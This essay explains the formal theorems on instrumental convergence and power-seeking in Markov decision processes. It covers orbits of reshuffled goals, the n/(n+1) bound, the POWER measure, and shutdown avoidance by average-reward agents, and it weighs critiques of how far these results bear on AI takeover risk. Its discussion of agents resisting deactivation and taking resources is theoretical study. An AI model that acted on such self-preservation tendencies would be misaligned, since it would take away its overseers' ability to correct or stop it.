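# How the features a goal depends on change predictions of power-seeking

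## Goals, features and what "most goals" means

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping options open. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show such tendencies unless these were explicitly counteracted. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed this idea into the thesis that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals, because those goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations.

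Both arguments are informal, and "a wide range of final goals" could mean nearly all goals or just a lot of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, stated the claim mathematically and proved that in many simple environments, keeping options open is best for most goals. But the meaning of "most" depends on which population of goals is counted, and there is more than one to choose from. A goal might depend on the state of the world at each moment, on the full sequence of the agent's observations, on the agent's own actions, or on a few summary facts such as the number of coins in a purse. In some of these populations almost every goal favors keeping options open, while in others the goals are evenly split.

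### Markov decision processes

Most of the theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards). At each step, the process is in one of finitely many states, and the agent picks an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The goal here is the reward function, which assigns a number to each state. A policy assigns an action to each state.

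Rewards arrive over time, so comparing policies requires a way to add them up. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value.

There is a second way to do this sum, and it does most of the work in what follows. Instead of going through time step by step, go through the states, and ask how often the policy visits each one. The state occupancy f of a policy lists, for every state s, the expected discounted number of visits f(s); Turner and colleagues call it a visit distribution. If r lists the rewards of the states in the same order, the value of the policy is

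f·r = Σ f(s) r(s).

A policy affects this product only through its occupancy, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same value under every reward function on states, even if they differ in other ways.

One environment in the same paper contains a room with a lower and an upper position. From the lower position, the agent can stay where it is or step up; from the upper position, it has to step back down. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent starts at the lower position. If it stays there forever, its occupancy is 10 for the lower position and 0 for the upper. If it alternates, the occupancies are about 5.26 and 4.74. Both pairs add up to 10 because the discounted number of steps is always 1/(1 − γ). Alternating can therefore be better than staying only for a goal that rewards the upper position more than the lower.

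As γ approaches 1, these totals grow without limit, so they are usually multiplied by 1 − γ. In the limit, the rescaled totals give the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. The agent that stays spends all its time at the lower position, while the agent that alternates spends half its time at each. Average reward depends only on these shares, so anything that happens before the agent settles down has no effect on it. Such models usually represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. The average reward of a policy that ends in a terminal state is the reward of that state, so under average reward a small problem often reduces to a list of possible endings.

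### Feature maps

Nearly all goals that people write down depend on only a few features of a state, although a reward function can give every state its own arbitrary number. A designer might reward a game-playing agent for points, for example, or a warehouse robot for parcels delivered. A feature map x turns each state s into a list of numbers, x(s), one for each feature. The goal is then a list of weights w, also one per feature, and the reward of a state is w·x(s).

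Now put this reward into the formula for the value of a policy. Write F for the matrix that has one column per state, each column being the feature list of that state. Then

value = Σ f(s) (w·x(s)) = w·(Σ f(s) x(s)) = w·(Ff).

The vector Ff is the expected feature total, meaning the amount of each feature that the policy is expected to produce, with later amounts discounted. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this "successor features". The weights apply only to this total, not to the occupancy itself, so two policies with the same total tie for every possible w. If their totals differ, at least one choice of w separates them, such as the difference between the two totals.

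In the room with two positions, suppose the only features are which room the agent is in. Staying and alternating both produce a total of 10 for this room and 0 for every other, so no choice of weights can make one better than the other. If we add a feature for standing at the upper position, without changing the environment, staying and alternating total 0 and 4.74 on that feature, respectively. Staying is then better under some goals and alternating under others. In general, two occupancies f and f′ tie for every goal exactly when F(f − f′) = 0, and a map F with few features sends many differences to zero. Whether it removes a difference that matters, such as the one between continuing to run and shutting down, depends on both the features and the environment.

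Goals over raw states are the special case with one feature per state, so F is the identity matrix and the expected feature total is the state occupancy. The same algebra covers goals that depend on more than the current state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) lets an "outcome" be a state, a complete trajectory or the receipt of an item, and describes each option by the weight it puts on every outcome. With one feature per possible history, a policy is represented by the probability it gives each history, and the goal may assign each history any value.

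The restriction to weighted sums is fairly mild, because the goals it excludes depend mainly on which features are listed. The goal of owning exactly three coins is not a weighted sum if the only feature is the number of coins, but it becomes one if "owns exactly three coins" is added as a feature.

### Counting reshuffled goals

The smallest useful example comes from the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats things in a maze and avoids ghosts. Turner and Tadepalli strip it down to three endings. If the agent goes one way, a ghost kills it at once. If it goes the other way, it survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal gives these endings the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to hand out the three numbers:

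| Die | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Four of the six arrangements make survival best, and two make death best. Any three different utilities would give the same split as 10, 5 and 0, because the highest is assigned to death in a third of the arrangements.

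The six rows form an orbit, which is the set of all goals that one can obtain from a single goal by reshuffling which outcome gets which value. With a feature map, the reshuffling instead changes which feature gets which weight. The first definition of "most goals" considers each orbit separately. It compares a larger set of options B with a smaller set A by counting the goals in the orbit for which the best option in B is strictly better than the best in A, and the goals for which it is strictly worse. Turner and Tadepalli say that B wins for most goals, with strength n, if the first count is at least n times the second in every orbit. In the Pac-Man example, the strength is 2.

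At strength 1, this is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split satisfies it. Turner and colleagues use this strength-1 definition, and to get a stronger claim they add a condition under which the reverse claim fails.

The second way is to draw a goal at random and ask how probable it is that B wins. If the utilities of the three endings are drawn independently from the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, death is best with probability one third. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats the random draw as a model of ignorance about what an agent ultimately wants. Someone who knows nothing about the goal has no reason to expect high utility on one outcome rather than another, so every assignment of utilities should be as likely as any reshuffling of those utilities among the outcomes. Tarsney calls such a distribution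 symmetric. His only other assumptions are that every region of possible utilities has positive probability and that goals indifferent between all outcomes almost never come up.

If a distribution over goals is symmetric, a share that holds in every orbit implies the corresponding probability, because given the orbit a random goal belongs to, all members of that orbit are equally likely. Turner and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards drawn independently from the same distribution in every state.

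The converse is false. Suppose one action leads to outcome a for certain and another leads to b or c with equal probability. If a goal gives value 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others, the second action is better in two of the goal's three reshufflings, those where the valued outcome is b or c. If a goal gives value 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third, the first action is better in two of three. Neither action is therefore better for most goals in every orbit, and a symmetric distribution can favour either one, depending on how much weight it gives to each kind of goal. Tarsney avoids this problem by counting something as a convergent instrumental goal only if the claim holds for every distribution that meets his conditions.

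### Copies, and the n/(n+1) bound

An orbit quickly becomes too large to list by hand, since ten outcomes with different utilities already give 3,628,800 reshufflings. The alternative is to compare the structure of A and B.

B contains a copy of A if swapping some outcomes in pairs turns every option in A into an option in B. B contains n copies of A if there are n such swaps and each leaves the copies made by the others unchanged. In the Pac-Man example, A contains only death, and B contains the cherry and the apple. Swapping death with the cherry gives one copy, and swapping death with the apple gives another. Neither swap affects the other's fruit, so B contains two copies of A. If the agent has options outside both sets, the swaps must also leave the full set of options unchanged.

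Given n copies, B is at least as good as A for at least n/(n+1) of the goals in every orbit. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for a broad class of decision procedures they call retargetable, but the argument is short for an agent that picks the best option.

If A strictly beats B under a goal in the orbit, applying any of the n exchanges to that goal's utilities gives a new goal under which B strictly beats A. The exchange swaps the value of A with the value of its copy inside B. The copy was worth less than A before the swap, so A is now worth less than the copy. In the table, one exchange turns the row 10, 5, 0 into 5, 10, 0, and the other turns it into 0, 5, 10.

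Each goal that prefers A therefore yields n goals that prefer B. These new goals would be double counted if two different goals led to the same one. This cannot happen if both went through the same exchange, because applying the exchange again recovers a single original. Now suppose they went through different exchanges, the first and the second. The first exchange raises the first copy to the value that A had and leaves the second copy at its old, lower value, so the first copy ends up strictly better than the second. By the same reasoning, the second exchange makes the second copy strictly better than the first. No single goal can satisfy both, so all the new goals are different.

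For every goal in the orbit under which A is better, there are thus at least n under which B is better. Leaving out goals under which A and B tie, B's share is at least n/(n+1). Ties count toward B's share if the claim is that B is "at least as good", but they can push the share below this bound if the claim is that B is strictly better. With utilities 10, 10 and 0, for example, the Pac-Man orbit has only three members. Survival is at least as good as death in all three but strictly better in only one, because death ties with a fruit for best in the other two.

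The guaranteed share is one half with one copy, two thirds with two, and 500/501, or about 99.8%, with 500. Turner and colleagues had conjectured that an action leading to 500 times as many options as another would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions, and the later paper proved a theorem of that form.

The bound follows from matching structure, and having more options is not enough. For example, a set of a thousand certain outcomes contains no copy of the fair coin flip from the last example, because renaming outcomes can't turn a gamble into a certainty. Survival might still be best for nearly every goal in such an environment, but showing that would require a different argument.

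Even if two comparisons each hold for most goals, they may not both hold for most goals at once. If each holds in two thirds of an orbit, the overlap may be as small as one third. Turner and colleagues give this warning about their own ranking of three states. They prove that each pairwise comparison holds for most goals, but not that the whole ranking does.

### Which reshuffled goals are possible

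The proof takes a goal under which death is best and produces others under which survival is best. This is valid mathematics, but using it to predict the behavior of agents people build assumes that those agents could have the new goals.

Turner and Tadepalli build this assumption into their theorem by requiring the exchanged goals to belong to the set of goals under consideration and counting only the orbit members in that set. Suppose the plausible goals, meaning those that designers or training could in fact produce, are only the two rows of the table that give death the value 10. Then death is best for every plausible goal, even though the environment and the copies are unchanged. If the plausible goals are only the rows that give death 0, survival is always best. The theorem does not need the complete orbit, though. The three rows (10, 5, 0), (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10) are enough for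 the two-thirds bound because they include both exchanges of the one goal that prefers death.

Even with a complete orbit, counting weights every member equally, but real goals may not be equally common. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some members of an orbit more likely than others. They add that goals without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

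Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the point much more forcefully. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. If the value of shutdown were swapped with that of a state in one of the rooms, the agent would go into that room instead. But the agent acts on the values it has, and its behavior under rearranged values is little evidence of what it will do. He suggests that the most natural reading of the theorems is that such an agent was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other arrangements of values.

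He is right about an agent whose goal is already known, and the orbit is irrelevant for such an agent. When the goal is unknown, the count is informative to the extent that the process that produced the goal treats the outcomes alike, or nearly so. Whether it does depends on the designers and training methods, so we can't establish it from the environment's symmetry.

A feature map restricts the set of possible goals. For example, a goal might give reward 1 to every position inside the room and 0 elsewhere. Reshuffling these rewards state by state can produce a goal that rewards the upper position and a spot in the corridor but not the lower position. No weights on "which room the agent is in" can express that goal, so it is not in the set, and a count that includes it doesn't describe goals that depend only on the features. If any weights are allowed, the swaps that always stay in the set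 are swaps of weights between features. The copies then have to exist among the expected feature totals, where two environments that look alike state by state can differ.

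## Goals over states: the original power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for goals that can give every state its own reward. These goals have one feature per state, and swapping the rewards of any two states produces another permitted goal. An environment with eight states is enough to illustrate most of their reasoning.

### The junction

An agent starts at a junction and can never return to it after leaving. It can go left, go right, or enter a terminal state that represents shutdown. Left and right each lead through a hall into a room with a lower and an upper position, and the agent can step from the hall to either one. In the left room, which is the one from the earlier example, the agent can stay at the lower position but has to step back down after every visit to the upper one. In the right room, it can stay at either position.

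Every route through a room includes one visit to the junction and γ discounted visits to the hall. The routes differ only in how the remaining visits divide between the two positions:

| Route inside the room | Visits to lower | Visits to upper | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower forever | γ²/(1 − γ) | 0 | undominated | undominated |
| Lower first, then alternating | γ²/(1 − γ²) | γ³/(1 − γ²) | dominated | dominated |
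| Upper once, then lower forever | γ³/(1 − γ) | γ² | dominated | dominated |
| Upper first, then alternating | γ³/(1 − γ²) | γ²/(1 − γ²) | undominated | dominated |
| Upper forever | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) | impossible | undominated |
| Lower once, then upper forever | γ² | γ³/(1 − γ) | impossible | dominated |

Shutdown allows one occupancy, with one visit to the junction and γ/(1 − γ) visits to the terminal state. Left allows four occupancies and right allows six.

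An occupancy is dominated if no combination of rewards and discount rate makes it strictly better than all the others. In the left room, the agent does best to go straight to the position with the higher reward. If that is the lower position, it should stay there, and if it is the upper one, it should return as often as it can. The other two routes are therefore dominated. In the right room, the agent does best to go to the better position and stay, so alternating is dominated. We can ignore dominated occupancies when working out the best achievable value, because for every goal at least one of the best occupancies is undominated.

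Swapping each state on the left with its counterpart on the right (hall with hall, lower with lower, upper with upper) turns each of the four left occupancies into the right occupancy in the same row of the table. The right set therefore contains a copy of the left set. It also contains two more occupancies, and one of them, staying at the upper position forever, is undominated.

Each room has exactly two undominated occupancies, so counting those would not separate left from right, but the exchange does. Suppose a goal assigns a reward of 10 to the upper left position, 8 to the upper right and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. In the left room, the agent can collect the 10 only on every other step, which is equivalent to about 5.3 per step, while in the right room it gets 8 on every step. After the exchange, the upper left gives 8 and the upper right gives 10, so right is better again. No goal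 makes left better both before and after the exchange, because the right room contains a copy of every option in the left room.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, is a state's average best achievable value across a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from state s under the reward function R, and E averages over reward functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front turns the remaining discounted sum into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

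Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the terminal state, the agent gets the same reward at every step, which averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. From the lower right position, the agent can spend all its future steps at whichever of the two positions has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.

The lower left position takes a little more work. Let a be the reward there and b the reward at the upper left. If a is larger, the agent stays and gets a at every step. If b is larger, it alternates and gets b, a, b, a and so on. Either way, the first, third and fifth steps yield the larger of the two rewards, and the steps between them yield a. These average 2/3 and 1/2, and after discounting, the even-numbered steps weigh γ times as much as the odd-numbered ones. Therefore

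POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

This is about 0.588 at γ = 0.9 and falls to 7/12, or about 0.583, as γ approaches 1. It is between the values for the other two states at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER. Each hall has the same POWER as the lower position in its room, because it offers the same next moves. Under uniform rewards, going right therefore seeks more POWER than going left, and going left seeks more than shutting down.

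But the ranking depends on the distribution. If D puts all its probability on a goal that rewards only the terminal state, the terminal state has the maximum POWER of 1 and both rooms have 0. Turner and colleagues therefore make claims about most distributions in every orbit, reshuffling a whole distribution of rewards instead of a single goal. A known goal is the special case of a distribution that puts all its probability on one reward function.

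### Two theorems for every discount rate

F(s) is the set of occupancies available from state s, and F_nd(s) is the set of undominated ones. The symbol ≥most denotes "most" at strength 1, which means that in every orbit, the left side is larger at least as often as it is smaller.

Proposition 6.6 concerns POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1,

POWER_D(s, γ) ≥most POWER_D(s′, γ).

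If F_nd(s) also includes an occupancy outside that copy, the reverse claim fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The lower right position meets both conditions when compared with the lower left. From the lower left, the agent can stay or alternate, and from the lower right it can also step up and stay there.

The proof takes one line of inequalities. Let L(D) and R(D) be the POWER of the lower left and lower right positions under D, and let φD be the distribution after the exchange. Whatever the agent can achieve from the left under D, it can achieve from the right under φD, so L(D) ≤ R(φD). Exchanging twice restores D, so L(φD) ≤ R(D) as well. If the left has more POWER under D, then

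L(φD) ≤ R(D) < L(D) ≤ R(φD),

and the right has more POWER under φD. Each distribution that favors the left is thus paired with a different one that favors the right.

Proposition 6.9 concerns actions. Let F_a be the occupancies available from s if the agent starts with action a, and let P_D(s, a, γ) be the probability that a is optimal for a goal drawn from D. Suppose F_a contains a copy of F_a′. Then:

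- action a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions, provided that the agent cannot return to s after a′;
- P_D(s, a, γ) ≥most P_D(s, a′, γ), provided that the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of those two actions at s, or an action with identical effects.

Both claims hold at every discount rate. If some undominated occupancy in F_a is outside the copy, the reverse claims fail for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The junction meets all these conditions when a is going right and a′ is going left, so going right seeks more POWER and is optimal more often.

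On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Turner gave an everyday example. Before shopping, you can phone a friend to ask for a lift or to end the friendship. If you end it, you can still do everything you could have done after the friendly call, except get a lift. Keeping the friendship is therefore better for most goals, however patient you are. Turner added that the requirement is delicate, because one part of the environment has to fit exactly inside another.

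The requirement already fails for shutdown at this junction. An agent that shuts down is in the same state from its first step onward, while an agent that enters a room passes through a hall first. Neither room's set of occupancies therefore contains a copy of the single shutdown occupancy, and proposition 6.9 does not apply. Thorstad, summarizing the theorems, states that going left is optimal at least as often as shutdown for most goals at every discount rate. This is false for at least one orbit, the eight goals that give reward 1 to every state except one, which gets 0. When γ is strictly between 0 and 1, left is strictly better if the 0 falls on the terminal state. Shutdown is strictly better if it falls on the left hall or on the lower left position, which the agent cannot avoid if it goes left. The other five goals are ties, so shutdown is strictly better for two goals and left for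 one.

Going left still gives the agent more POWER than shutting down for most distributions, because POWER at the hall leaves out the hall's own reward. The proof that agents avoid shutdown needs a different assumption, which removes the hall from consideration.

### Average reward and shutdown

Under average reward, only the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state matters. From a state s, the agent can achieve various distributions of these shares, which Turner and colleagues call recurrent state distributions, or RSD(s). The junction has six: resting in the terminal state, resting at the lower left, alternating on the left, resting at either position on the right, and alternating on the right. Only alternating on the right is dominated.

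Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of endings, D₁ and D₂, both available from s. Suppose that D₁ contains a copy of D₂, and that the endings in these two sets share no states with any undominated ending outside them. Then for most distributions over goals, the probability that some ending in D₁ is optimal is at least as high as the probability for D₂:

P_D(D₁, average) ≥most P_D(D₂, average).

The reverse fails if D₁ has an undominated ending outside the copy. The theorem doesn't restrict which states the agent visits before it settles down, so it applies to many environments where proposition 6.9 does not.

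Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single resting state, meaning a state in which the agent can remain forever. If the agent can be sure of reaching a resting state x and at least one other, then for most distributions

P_D(RSD(s) without x, average) ≥most P_D(x, average).

With a third resting state, the reverse fails.

The corollary is about where the agent stays, so the agent may still pass through x. A robot that could idle at the center of a room will usually have something better to do than idle there forever, but it may well cross the center on its way elsewhere. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, so it must never enter one if it is to end up anywhere else. Shutdown is a terminal state, so average-reward agents tend to avoid it when there are other places to rest.

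From the junction, the agent can reach three resting states besides shutdown. Each provides a copy of the shutdown ending, so by the n/(n+1) bound, avoiding shutdown is at least as good for at least three quarters of every orbit. If rewards are independent and uniform, a direct calculation shows that shutdown is best for about 24% of goals, going left for 29% and going right for 47%.

The same argument applies to Pac-Man. Turner and colleagues consider a position in which going left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of endings available. Average-reward agents tend not to go left there, even though most of their reward functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

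### How the discount rate matters

These tendencies depend on the agent giving weight to later rewards. At γ = 0, the agent's choice at the junction depends only on the reward of the next state, which is the left hall, the right hall or the terminal state. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward. A larger room beyond a hall doesn't make the agent more likely to choose that hall.

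Turner's explainer, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, shows the change in a smaller game. The agent can take candy immediately, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. It keeps its choice forever. With uniform rewards, an agent that barely cares about the future waits for half of all goals. As γ approaches 1, this rises to two thirds, because two of the three permanent outcomes are available only by waiting. The explainer also describes a Tic-Tac-Toe position where every move but one ends the game, and the other leaves five final boards open. If the agent cares enough about the future, that move is best for 50% of goals, and each game-ending move is best for 10%.

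Because POWER is continuous in the discount rate, an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 under some distribution also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The explainer gives a similar result for optimality at discount rates near 1, but it assumes that rewards are independent and identically distributed across states. Turner and colleagues leave the more general case to future work. The orbit in which shutdown beats left shows one difficulty. Under average reward, a 0 in the left hall has no effect, so left ties with shutdown, but any discounting breaks the tie in favor of shutdown.

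If an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. For a patient agent, whose γ is close to 1, large differences in POWER therefore come from moves that it can't quickly undo.

### What the state features contribute

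Swapping left and right exchanges the rewards within each of three pairs of states, which is possible only because every state has its own weight. If goals had to give the upper right and lower right positions the same weight, the right room's extra undominated occupancy would no longer give it an advantage.

The choice of states also determines how many endings there are. In the Pac-Man example, the game-over state shows the final configuration of the board, so deaths at different points in the game are different states, and a goal can value them differently. Filan asked on AXRP what happens if the screen says only "game over", regardless of how the game went. If every game must eventually end there, every policy has the same average reward, and Turner agreed that average-reward agents then have no particular tendency to stay alive. Filan thought this made them a poor model of how a capable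 agent would play. Turner agreed and suggested using discount rates close to 1 instead. The rewards collected before the screen appears still matter to a discounted agent, so whether it tends to stay alive depends on comparing whole occupancies, which requires a more exact match than counting endings does.

Some environments contain such matches naturally. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its possible endings fall into three similar sets, one for each room. But randomness that affects only some parts of the environment can break the match. Suppose that whenever the robot tries to stay at a position in the right room, it has a 1% chance of slipping to the room's other position. If it tries to rest at the lower position and returns after every slip, it spends about 99% of its time there and 1% at the upper position. In the left room, the robot can spend all of its time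 at the lower position, and no relabelling turns 100% into 99% and 1%. The right set no longer contains a copy of the left set, so the theorem gives no result for comparing the two rooms, although the right room is nearly as good as before.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness of this kind makes the condition hard to satisfy, and they leave sets that are almost similar to future work. Turner said on AXRP that he suspected a slightly weaker conclusion would still hold after a tiny change in the transition probabilities. That seems likely for most ordinary distributions of rewards, since small changes in the occupancies produce small changes in value. But the conclusion would apply only to a stated distribution, because in an orbit where many goals are tied, a tiny change can break all the ties the same way.

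### When seeking POWER is a detour

POWER is the average of what optimal agents achieve, but this definition does not guarantee that optimal agents seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix, with uniform rewards and γ = 1. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of goals.

A line of three positions gives the same numbers. The agent chooses whether to enter at the first position or the second, and from then on it can stay where it is or move to the next position, but never go back. Entering at the first lets it settle at any of the three, and the highest of three rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 3/4. Entering at the second leaves two positions, and the higher of their rewards averages 2/3. But the agent benefits from entering at the first position only if that position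 has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, entering there only delays its arrival at a better position.

On AXRP, Turner illustrated how an action can increase power but be suboptimal for most goals, using the example of a person who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. Spending an extra moment to upgrade the teleporter would give this person more power, but it would waste time for nearly every destination. POWER averages the value of the best plan over goals, so a large benefit to a few goals can raise it. Whether an action tends to be optimal depends on how many goals it is best for, regardless of how much each one gains.

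The two measures agree at a proper fork, where the actions lead to separate sets of endings and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set seeks more POWER and also tends to be optimal under average reward. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible. The line of three positions has no such fork, because the agent can reach the second and third positions whichever way it enters.

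POWER also assumes that the agent can find its best policy. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but this hardly gives you the power to win the lottery. To handle this, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER based on the policies an agent would actually produce. In their example, the first branch has two endings that are easy to find. The second has three, but two of them require the agent to pick the single correct action out of an enormous number. For an optimal agent, the second branch has more POWER. An agent that knows only the easy actions can find two endings in the first branch and one in the second, so the first branch has more POWER under the new definition.

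### From keeping options to taking resources

Turner and colleagues prove that, in finite, fully observable environments, optimal policies tend to keep options open when the required copies exist, and average-reward policies tend to avoid terminal states when the agent could settle elsewhere. In their discussion, they go beyond these results and write that average-reward agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that, for discount rates near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents.

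The conjecture concerns humans and a shared stock of resources, which are absent from both the theorems and the junction. The model can represent money or computing power as states from which more occupancies are available, in which case gaining them would raise POWER. That doesn't show whether the agent has to take them from someone else. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies would disempower other agents.

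Thorstad calls this gap "premise shifting". An argument that AI threatens humanity's control over its future needs the premise that many agents would pursue some goal far enough to permanently disempower humanity. According to Thorstad, the theorems instead support the claim that an agent which already has such a goal will resist shutdown. This would answer the objection that people could turn a dangerous agent off, but it gives no reason to expect agents to have such goals.

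He considers two ways to close the gap. The first is that keeping options open might require an agent to take as many resources as it can. But disempowering humans might also close off options, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. And an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that seeking POWER might be dangerous in itself. But an agent with high POWER is merely well placed to achieve its goals, which could include helping people or saving whales.

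Thorstad is right that the conjecture does not follow from the theorems, and Turner and colleagues label it a conjecture. But his description of what the theorems support is a little narrow. The results on keeping options open apply to goals in general and do not assume that the agent already wants to disempower anyone. If an environment offered more endings to an agent that took control from humans, the same counting would apply. Supporting the conjecture would still require showing that realistic environments have this structure, and that the goals of real agents are spread over the endings evenly enough for the count to matter.

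Turner has offered informal arguments for the further step. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he adds the premise that most possible goals conflict with human ones, and infers that an agent would very probably resist correction. On the AXRP podcast, he argued that people already compete for power, so an AI's easiest ways of gaining more would mostly involve taking it from them. He also said that he had no formal account of settings in which one agent's gain need not be another's loss. These arguments are reasons to take the conjecture seriously, but they rest on beliefs about the world that can't be derived from the symmetries of a decision process.

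Even shutdown avoidance does not imply catastrophe without further premises. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if self-preservation is useful for many goals, it does not follow that agents would preserve themselves through acts leading to existential catastrophe. In the junction, the agent avoids shutdown simply by walking into a room. It has no conflict with an operator and gives up only the reward it would have received in the terminal state.

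Turner came to think much less of the theorems as evidence about AI. He said on AXRP that the paper alone should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world AI risk, since it assumes optimal policies and full observability. In May 2023, he wrote in a note added to his explainer that it was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because he thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in training.

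## Goals over observation histories

At the junction, no relabelling of states could match shutdown with a room, because every route into a room passes through a hall. Goals over observation histories avoid this obstacle. An observation history is the complete sequence of what the agent observes, without its actions, and each history can have its own utility. If nothing in the environment happens by chance, every policy produces exactly one history, and the utilities of any two histories can be swapped. The theorems of Turner and colleagues then apply to any two actions, because the set of histories left open by the action with more options always contains a copy of the other action's set. If chance plays a part, the match can still fail, as it did for the robot that slipped.

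### Flipping pixels

Turner devised an environment to show how strong the tendency can become. An agent observes a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels for 50 steps and must flip one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and the image stays frozen whatever it does afterwards. After any other first flip, it can keep flipping any pixel, including pixel 1.

Suppose the agent flips pixel 2 first. It has 49 flips left, with 10,000 choices for each, and every sequence of flips produces a different sequence of images. There are therefore 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶, possible histories after this flip, but only one after death. Swapping the death history's utility with that of each of the others gives 10¹⁹⁶ copies. By the n/(n+1) bound, flipping pixel 2 is at least as good as dying for at least 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1) of the goals in every orbit. Turner compares this with picking two atoms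 at random from the universe. They are about 10¹¹⁷ times more likely to be the same atom than a random goal is to favor death.

The result also covers a partial loss of control. Suppose that flipping pixel 1 first doesn't kill the agent but leaves it able to flip only pixels 1 and 2. It then has 2⁴⁹ histories, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, and the histories available after flipping pixel 2 contain about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ copies of that set. (Turner's figure of 10¹⁸² is slightly too high, because he rounds 2⁴⁹ down to 10¹⁴.)

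### Counting with four pixels

A smaller version of the example has four pixels, all white at the start, and an episode with a first flip and three later ones. Flipping pixel 1 first leaves one possible history. Each of the other three first flips leaves 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so survival allows 192 histories. If the histories' utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the 193 histories is equally likely to be the best. Survival is therefore best for 192/193 of goals, or about 99.5%.

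The share of goals for which survival is best falls to 8/9, or about 89%, if goals depend only on the final screen. Every flip changes the number of black pixels by one, so after four flips this number is even. Eight of the 16 possible screens have an even number: the blank screen, the six with two black pixels, and the one that is all black. The agent can reach all eight after any first flip it survives. If it dies, the final screen has only pixel 1 black, so survival can lead to eight of the nine possible final screens.

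With four pixels and 50 steps, the share is again 8/9. Fifty flips also leave an even number of black pixels, so the surviving agent can reach only eight of the 16 final screens. Turner counts all 16 and gets 16/17, which would be right if the agent could also leave the image unchanged for a step. The slip does not affect his main point that there are far fewer final screens than histories. Over 50 steps, a surviving agent has about 10³⁰ possible histories but only eight possible final screens.

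The parity also matters because, with three flips in total instead of four, a surviving agent could finish with only pixel 1 black too. Any final image the agent could reach by dying would then also be reachable by surviving, so no goal that depends only on the final pixels could make death strictly better.

### Why rewards on states weaken the tendency

When Turner counts final screens, he models an agent that gets rewards for states. He treats the last screen as a terminal state, so the average reward is the reward of that screen. Two histories that end on the same screen therefore have the same value under every goal. Each copy of the death ending must have a different final screen, so there can't be more copies than final screens, no matter how many histories lead to them.

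Turner calls the tendency strong for goals over histories and moderate for goals over states. "Moderate" fits the four-pixel image but is too weak for the large one. With 10,000 pixels and 50 flips, surviving allows about 10²⁰⁰ histories. Most of them differ from others only in the order of the flips, which the final screen doesn't show, but together they still lead to about 3 × 10¹³⁵ different final screens. Death leads to only one, so almost every goal over final screens favors survival.

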